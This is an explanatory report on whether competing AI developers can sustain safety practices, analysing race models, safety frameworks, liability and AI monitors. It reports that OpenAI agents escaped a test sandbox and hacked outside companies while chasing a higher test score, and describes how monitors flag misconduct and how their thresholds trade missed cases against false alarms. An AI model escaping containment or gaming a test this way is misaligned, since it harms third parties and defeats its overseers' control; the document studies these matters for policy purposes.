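# Whether Racing AI Developers Can Sustain Safety Practices, and Whether AI Can Police AI

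## The race, the safety practices at stake, and the idea of AI overseers

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). An AI race is a competition among companies or states in which the first to build more capable AI gains a large reward. A safety practice is anything a developer does to find or reduce harm from its models, the trained programs at the core of AI products. Developers test their models, monitor them in use, guard them against theft and sometimes hold back their release. These practices take time, computing power and staff that a developer could use to get ahead.

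Can developers keep up their safety practices while they race, and can AI systems do much of the work of overseeing other AI systems where people are too few or too slow? These questions are connected because AI oversight is itself a safety practice that requires its own resources, and a race can weaken it like any other.

Recent events have made both questions practical. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

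### Who is racing, and for what

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and Meta is also in the field. Alibaba is one of the Chinese developers. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every economically relevant domain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the investment behind that roadmap at over 53 billion dollars.

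Governments take part as funders, regulators and cheerleaders. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Whether China's government is racing in the same sense is less clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese public rhetoric nor the evidence on investment supports the idea. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

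*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists the winner's gains as influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions more ordinary gains for a company, such as customers who find it costly to switch and an early claim on scarce hardware, data and researchers. Some strategists think a state could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate every other country.

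Winning the race may be worth less than it seems. Askell and her co-authors point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research at no cost. The race may also have no finish line, in which case the leader would have to keep defending its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals can steal the leader's model or train their own on its answers.

Investors press in the other direction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published in September 2026, former US Treasury official Connor Martin noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. AI stocks fell that month when the heads of the leading American companies called for slower development.

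### The safety practices and what they cost

Testing before release involves checking whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, and having experts attack its safeguards. This work mostly takes expert time, and it recurs with every new version. OpenAI can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it relies on a growing set of automated tests, which it described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It keeps its experts for occasional "deep dives" that check whether the automated tests measure the right things.

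A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model must pass before further training or release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. The group takes few resources to run, but following the framework can slow development when a model reaches one of these levels. OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra may have done so in August 2026. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed development and stopped internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber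 capabilities* (2026). If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risks have really changed and saying so publicly.

The best figures for the remaining practices come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes what the company changed after its agents' escape. Monitoring what a model does while it works adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work uses, though the share varies a good deal by type of work.

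Security includes both preventing theft and containing the models themselves. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems so that code written by a model runs in isolation from the internet and from other internal networks. It said the work came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

Some safety measures simply delay training. OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. A company that believes a rival is a month behind would see a two-week pause as giving up half its lead.

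### The conflict in two tables

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to keep or cut their safety practices without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives each company's payoff, where a higher number is a better result for that company. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to set out the case for racing before arguing against it. For now, only the order of the numbers matters.

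| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safety** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps its safety practices, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by cutting them. If B cuts, A gets 0 by keeping its practices and 2 by cutting them. Whatever B does, A does better by cutting, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both cut, and each gets 2 when it could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When companies trim their safety work over time because the others do or might, the result is a race to the bottom.

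The reward for cutting safety alone could fall from 4 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, if a regulator fined the careless company, customers left it, or its rushed model caused a disaster that hurt the company along with everyone else.

| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safety** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A cuts safety** | A 2, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B cuts its safety practices, A still does better by cutting its own. But if B keeps them, A now does better by keeping its own, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Both companies keeping their practices is now a stable outcome, and so is both cutting them, because neither company gains by switching alone. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone.

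Askell and her co-authors compare the expected value of each choice, given the probability *p* that one company assigns to the other cooperating. In the second table, a stag hunt, keeping safety is worth 3*p* to A and cutting it is worth 2 whatever B does, so A should keep safety if it thinks the chance that B will do so is greater than two in three. The companies therefore need assurance about each other. In the first table, a prisoner's dilemma, cutting safety is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, which is more than 3*p* for any probability. Even complete confidence in B gives A no reason to keep safety, so somebody has to change the payoffs.

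Much of the dispute about AI races is over which table describes them. Martin thinks the leading companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest between states for superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of the second table. Abraham and her co-authors derive both games from a single model. In their model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from improving one's chance of being first exceeds the shared loss from a riskier AI, and a coordination problem when the loss is larger.

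*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates how likely disaster must be before a mutual pause is at least as good for a side as building superintelligence alone. If nobody builds it, everyone gets zero. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if the system stays under control and loses *D* if it does not, and the chance of losing control is *q*. Building alone is better than a mutual pause only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, or equivalently if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make the race a stag hunt. If they are equal, it takes a 50% chance. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured *W* or *D*, and one reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will abolish death from ageing may put an enormous value on winning.

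Real races may fit neither table. Roussel and his co-authors find conditions in which the leader has good reason to pause while the company or state trailing it has good reason to race, because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which players do better if all are careless than if all are careful, until the maximum risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

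The fact that competitors are racing does not show that racing is good for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

### AI overseers and the two ways they fail

An AI overseer is an AI system that checks, judges or restrains another AI system. Some are monitors, which read a running system's actions or its written reasoning (the text it produces while working through a task) and flag misconduct. Others are AI auditors, which examine a model or its records before release or after an incident. AI overseers are attractive because AI agents now produce far more activity than any staff could read.

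The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 illustrates how an AI overseer works. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to human staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

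A missed case is misconduct that an overseer fails to flag, and a false alarm is harmless behaviour that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the overseer flags.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are misconduct, and an overseer catches 9 of the 10 with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so staff receive about 109 alarms, of which only about one in twelve is real. At half an hour each, checking them takes more than 50 hours. The company could make the overseer less sensitive, so that the false-alarm rate drops to 0.1% but the overseer catches only 6 of the 10. Staff would then have about 16 alarms to check, which takes a single day, but the overseer would miss 4 cases instead of 1. A company in a hurry has good reason to prefer the second setting, and the change will look like an improvement to anyone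 who sees only the number of alarms.

Four positions run through the debate over racing and oversight, and the same company can hold more than one of them.

- Racing defeats safety, because a developer that cuts corners to catch up "pushes all to speed up", in the words of a departing OpenAI researcher whom Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes.
- Competitors can sustain safety, because people and institutions will not adopt technology they do not trust, an argument that OpenAI's head of global affairs makes in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.
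- AI overseers can supply the safety that hurried humans cannot, since their abilities grow along with those of the models they watch, which is why OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.
- Only common rules, which bind every competitor at once, and examiners from outside the companies can secure safety, because work inside individual companies, as Lehane also concedes, "will not be enough".

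## The case that racing makes safety unsustainable

Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long argued for regulating AI, said, "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives." Axios quoted him in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, an article about Anthropic's decision to narrow the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Tegmark thought Anthropic was the most striking example because it had always talked the most about safety.

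His reasoning applies even if no one at these companies is reckless. If a company spends more on safety than its rivals, it falls behind and loses both the reward and its say in how carefully the leader proceeds. If the leader's system causes a catastrophe, the careful company suffers along with everyone else. So even a company that would rather go slowly has reason to keep up.

Some AI company heads describe their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read the exchange as a sign that each company would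 like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

Tegmark is less forgiving. He blames the companies for the race itself, because they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. He objects to leaving companies to restrain themselves, but he still has hopes for legislation.

The bleakest version of the argument concerns states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as a contest in which the winner gains lasting military and economic dominance over the loser. Because a catastrophe would strike both sides alike, it gives neither a reason to prefer finishing second, and making it worse deters neither of them. This reasoning applies if somebody is going to finish the race anyway, but a world in which nobody finishes it could be much safer.

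In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer can only keep safety or cut it. Economists and philosophers have also built models in which developers choose how much safety to keep. With these models, one can calculate how much a given amount of competition reduces safety.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later authors have built on or argued with. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

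A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader would like to be completely safe, because its payoff from winning is simply *s*. But every precaution lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. To get past, the follower must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and since that is also its chance of success, overtaking is worth about *s* − *d*. If the follower stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower will therefore overtake if

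*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can sustain a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead (*d*) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, that is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level the follower's payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or stands aside, so it has nothing to gain by cutting corners. If the leader insisted on 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level of just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3 compared with 0.25 for standing aside. The leader's extra caution would let a less careful team win, and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%.

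The same formula gives the leader's safety level for other leads and enmities.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| **0.2** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At any enmity below 1, each team would rather see the other succeed than have a disaster. Even though they know all the relevant facts, the teams take almost no precautions when the race is close. Neither a comfortable lead nor goodwill between the teams is enough by itself, because safety depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity.

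Adding teams raises the risk of disaster in this model, because the best team is likely to have a smaller lead over the second best. Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. With *n* teams, the average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1). If *μ* and enmity are both 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. A higher *μ* lowers the risk, since differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. When *μ* is close to zero, no team takes any precautions.

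The paper describes as surprising its finding that more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. In its example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak is tempted to gamble, and two teams that know they are evenly matched can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race.

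Both findings have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability counts for little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The finding about information also depends on how close the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead in score decides the winner. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck and find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. They also find that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Two states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while two that discover they are close have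 more reason to cut corners. The effect of disclosure therefore depends partly on the size of the gap, which is hard to judge in AI. Public tests show the leading models close together, but companies keep their strongest systems to themselves.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that a company may keep racing even when the race has become so dangerous that winning is no longer worth the risk. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in what they call "doom". If the industry's total resources stay the same but more companies share them, each company puts a larger part of its budget into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

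There is also a critical number of companies above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. A company that stays out could still suffer a catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

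Suppose two companies are racing to build AGI, with a 30% chance that the race ends in catastrophe. A third company would lose 10 in a catastrophe and gain 6 by winning. If it stays out, its expected payoff is −3. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 35%, for an expected loss of 3.5, but it also has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, which adds 1.3. Its expected payoff from joining is therefore −2.2, so joining is the better choice for the company even though it makes the race more dangerous for everyone. The company would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give it a payoff of 0, but it can't bring that about alone.

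This would explain why the head of a company might warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology, and why that person might sincerely ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that industry-wide rules relieve each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a company can want them for selfish reasons.

In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of companies. Extra resources raise the risk when there are many companies, but when there are few, they may spend some of the extra on safety, so limiting computing power, a popular remedy, could backfire. According to the paper, more promising approaches are to reduce the number of competitors and support those that remain, or to run a cautious public project that gives private companies a reason to slow down.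 The paper also finds that a company can sometimes slow its rivals by committing itself to a safer pace, if they believe the commitment.

In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn reached a different conclusion, that two can be the most dangerous number of competitors. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning, but they also bring it closer to an unknown threshold beyond which everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer would be more careful than two competitors. Beyond two, each added player makes it less likely that a small loosening will change who wins. When all the players start level, the gain from loosening is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players, which gives 0.25 for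 two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The fear of catastrophe does not shrink at the same rate, so extra players make everyone more cautious, at least when they value winning much less than they fear catastrophe.

The two models therefore have conflicting implications for whether to merge the leading companies. In one, a fixed stock of chips and researchers is divided among more companies, while in the other, each player brings its own technology. The AI industry has features of both, since companies compete for the same scarce hardware and staff, but a new entrant with fresh investment adds to the total.

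Polborn's model also supports the case against self-restraint. In the model, the risk of catastrophe depends entirely on the least restricted system anywhere. A player that is more careful than its least careful rival gives up power without making anybody safer, so in any stable outcome all the players choose the same level of restriction. The player that values winning most sets that level. If a small technical advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, every player reduces its restrictions as far as it can, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

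### Why one company's restraint achieves little

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between a race and a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning by itself and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research to make their models more capable. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and each company chooses a share for capability research and keeps it constant throughout the period.

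Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up with time. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. A slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. It also spends longer at each level, which adds some danger, but with Gan's numbers the extra knowledge removes more danger than the extra time adds.

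Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A company moving fast can lower *H* a good deal by taking one more month, but as it slows, each further month lowers it less. The question is how large the reduction must be for a company to accept another month of delay.

Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together. One of them will still win the prize, so the industry's only loss from delay is that the money arrives later. Gan puts that loss at 0.25% a month, so a month of delay is worth taking if it lowers the hazard by at least that much (0.0025 on the scale of *H*).

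A company deciding for itself faces two further considerations.

- **The contest for the prize.** Gan assumes that the prize for commercial leadership makes up half of what the three companies stand to own at the end. A year's lead over two level rivals raises a company's chance of winning it from 33% to 55%. Each month of delay therefore costs the company about 2.5% of its expected payoff in lost chances, as well as the 0.25% for waiting, or 2.75% altogether.
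- **The harm to others.** A catastrophe would wipe out all three companies' stakes, but each company counts only the loss of its own. It values a reduction in the danger from its research at a third of what the reduction is worth to the industry.

A racing company will therefore accept another month only if the hazard falls by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the industry's requirement. If a lottery decided which company won the prize, speed would earn nothing, but each company would still ignore the harm to the other two and would require a fall of three times 0.25%, or 0.75%.

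| | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies racing** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No reward for speed** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest closes most of the gap between the race and the common rule. The chance of catastrophe would also fall a long way, to 33%, if the contest stayed but each company bore all the harm that its research adds. Because the two forces multiply each other, Gan averages over the order in which they are removed, and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

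A capability research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and few governments would impose one for years. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, it could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% at best.

Now suppose one company adopts the 0.06% share by itself. Its rivals cut their own research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, because with one competitor out of contention, each has slightly less to gain from being fast. The chance of catastrophe still falls only to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring, because each company's research carries a third of the total danger. If the rivals had kept to their original speed, the chance would have been about 61%, so their response makes little difference. By Gan's formula, the restrained company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to roughly one in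 eighty.

The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller relative to the companies' other business, a modest slowdown by one would lead the others to speed up. A company that hopes to lead by example, as Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think it sometimes can, would need to know which situation it is in. A promise by all three to slow down would not last without enforcement either, because each would gain by breaking it.

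Gan also considers a rule that makes every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety but does not limit its speed. The racing companies respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but a common rule on speed with the same safety share would reduce it to 4.1%. In Gan's calculations, companies also respond to more productive safety research by going faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the race to slow under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

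In theory, one other policy would work as well as the common rule. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would advance all of them, so both reasons for racing would disappear. In practice, companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and Gan doesn't address what foreign competitors would do with the findings.

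These figures describe an assumed scenario, not a forecast. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* offers the numbers "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty. Gan also assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, and sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them do so. The model therefore cannot show that companies race this hard, only that if they do, and the danger is this great, impatience and indifference to other companies' losses are not enough to explain the racing.

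Racing remains more dangerous than a common rule under a lower assumed risk, but the gap shrinks. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Racing then accounts for 44% of the difference on average, so the harm that companies do not bear becomes the larger cause. If full-speed development carries a chance below about 12%, impatience and the harm they do not bear would be enough to push companies beyond the speed that Gan assumes. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. However, a figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one for AI in general.

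### What the models assume

In all of these models, more safety means less speed or power. Armstrong and his co-authors subtract every unit of safety directly from a team's score. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors make safety and speed compete for the same budget, and in Gan's model the main safety measure is delay itself. This tradeoff applies to OpenAI's training pause and its monitoring, but not to its internal advisory group, which requires very few resources. Some safety work may even help a company compete, by making its AI systems more reliable or its customers more willing to use them. The models give no reason to expect a race to eliminate such practices. Their case that racing makes safety unsustainable is strongest for long delays and expensive safeguards, which are also the measures a company would most need if its AI systems became very dangerous.

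The models also depend on a large reward for being first. In Armstrong's model, only the winner builds an AI. In Gan's, a company that arrives a year late still has a fair chance of winning, but the results are sensitive to how much early arrival counts. If it counted for half as much, the racing companies would devote 8% of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it counted for twice as much, those figures would be 95% and 81%. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead in AI is worth.

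*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that must each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. If one releases early, the market finds out whether its system is safe, and the other company learns something about its own. A strong first-mover advantage can drive both to release too soon. When the advantage is weaker and tests are uninformative, each may wait too long, hoping the other will take the risk, even when the two would earn more if both released early. The danger of premature release is greater when the systems are built in similar ways, because a company that expects its own system to be safe then has reason to expect its rival's to be safe too, and so has more to gain by releasing first.

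Finally, teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, and companies in Gan's model choose a speed and stick to it. They can't slow down on condition that others do too, check whether the others comply, and speed up again if they don't. Real companies can do all of this, though imperfectly. This ability matters most when the danger is great. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously, and finds that they keep racing when the risk is low but that a high enough risk rules out a permanent race.

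## The case that competing developers can sustain safety

Companies racing to build AI can also copy or outdo one another's safety practices, which is called a race to the top. Dario Amodei and his co-founders hoped to start one when they set up Anthropic. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they aimed to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety.

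The case depends on rivals having selfish reasons to adopt a careful company's safety practices. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such a company can publish safety techniques for others to use, and that its risk analyses can help the public judge the whole industry. It can also win over researchers whom its rivals want to hire, which gives those rivals a reason to follow even if they don't care about safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

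Amodei does not name a practice that spread this way, but a public example followed his September essay. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside examiners with ongoing, employee-like access to the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that this was a great idea and promised that "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). But a promise is easy to make, and Altman said he would share the details later.

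Anthropic's finances support the claim that a company known for caution can prosper. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company has had two profitable quarters in a row and is beating OpenAI "at its own game". Karpf, a critic of the industry, still considers an unregulated race for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and objects to letting the leading company set everyone's pace. Anthropic's success also doesn't show how much its caution cost, or whether it would have grown faster with less.

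### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of imitation among developers. In 2023, the evaluation group METR and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, developed the idea and pitched it to AI companies. Anthropic published the first framework that September, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. The framework promised stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous.

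According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Governments followed, and in under three years a practice that one company had adopted voluntarily became a legal duty for its competitors. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all began to require leading developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

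Anthropic is judging its own influence here. Since METR's proposal was meant for the whole industry, the others might have adopted something similar without Anthropic's example. Even so, the sequence fits what the idea's designers wanted. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) says they hoped voluntary practices would serve as a trial run for regulation, because lawmakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure is feasible without slowing the industry much, and find it far easier to require what companies already do.

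The framework also made Anthropic's own models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help, on a few subjects such as biological weapons, according to Karnofsky. Besides the research, engineers had to build filters into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies that offered the models had to run the same filters. A publicly declared goal gave everyone a reason to cooperate, because missing it would have been embarrassing. Karnofsky is unsure that this goal deserved so much effort, but he regards the effort as proof that a framework can get a company to do things it would otherwise neglect.

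The main thing that spread was the duty to have a framework. Karnofsky acknowledges that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. Anthropic found its middle tier of safeguards practical, but concluded that the highest tiers might be impossible for one company to achieve. In February 2026 it replaced its implied promise to pause with goals it thought it could meet, and turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

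Imitation can also strengthen safety practices. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A harsher commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Karnofsky replies that no leading company would have kept such a promise anyway. He hopes rivals will copy the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, since outsiders could then compare the reports and press the weaker companies to improve. How hard they press will depend on how worried the public is.

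### Customers, courts and regulators

Companies in most industries pay for safety even without a race to the top. Customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, accidents damage a company's reputation, victims sue, and governments impose fines or stricter rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to avoid these consequences. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) is an early account of how the same incentives apply to AI.

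The paper examines why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market first, have not raced to the bottom. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the consequences of their failures, which keeps competition from pushing safety below a minimum level. On this view, a race to the bottom is a sign that an industry's institutions are immature, and better ones could stop it without ending competition.

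The floor is lower for AI, partly because buyers can't inspect a complex model and even its developer may not know how it will fail. A larger difficulty is that many possible victims are not customers. If a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants, the defendants suffer from the bias rather than the court. The table applies the paper's argument to harms of this kind.

| Force | Does it protect people who never bought the product? |
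|---|---|
| **Customers** | Only if buyers care about harm to others |
| **Reputation** | Partly, if the public learns of the harm and can trace it to the company |
| **Liability** | Yes, but only up to what the company and its insurers can pay, and only if victims can show who caused the harm |
| **Regulation** | Yes, if regulators understand the technology and companies cannot escape by moving abroad |

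The limit on liability matters most for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth five times that much to society. If the disaster prevented any court from enforcing a judgment, the company would have even less reason to pay.

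These calculations assume that companies care only about profit. Askell and her co-authors adopt that assumption as a worst case but don't believe it, and they warn that treating companies as purely selfish can help make them so. Employees and investors also care about how a company's products affect other people, and this usually pushes the company towards more safety.

### Competition among the companies that use AI

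Competition can lead companies to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells several competing firms access to its model. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the loss.

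The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model, which benefits every agency. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Finally, each agency can add its own safety training, which benefits only that agency, and the agencies compete for customers.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Suppose there are five agencies whose services are partial substitutes, at 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. Tsoy's formulas imply that for every $3.50 one agency gains by cutting its accident costs, the other four lose $2 in total, so the industry gains $1.50. The agency ignores its rivals' losses, so it values the improvement at 2.3 times its value to the industry. If doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents, each agency will buy about 50% more data than would maximize the five agencies' combined profits.

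But the same five agencies buy slightly too little once the calculation includes the benefit to consumers of cheaper services, even when it leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors also shrinks each agency's profits, which can reduce what it spends on safety.

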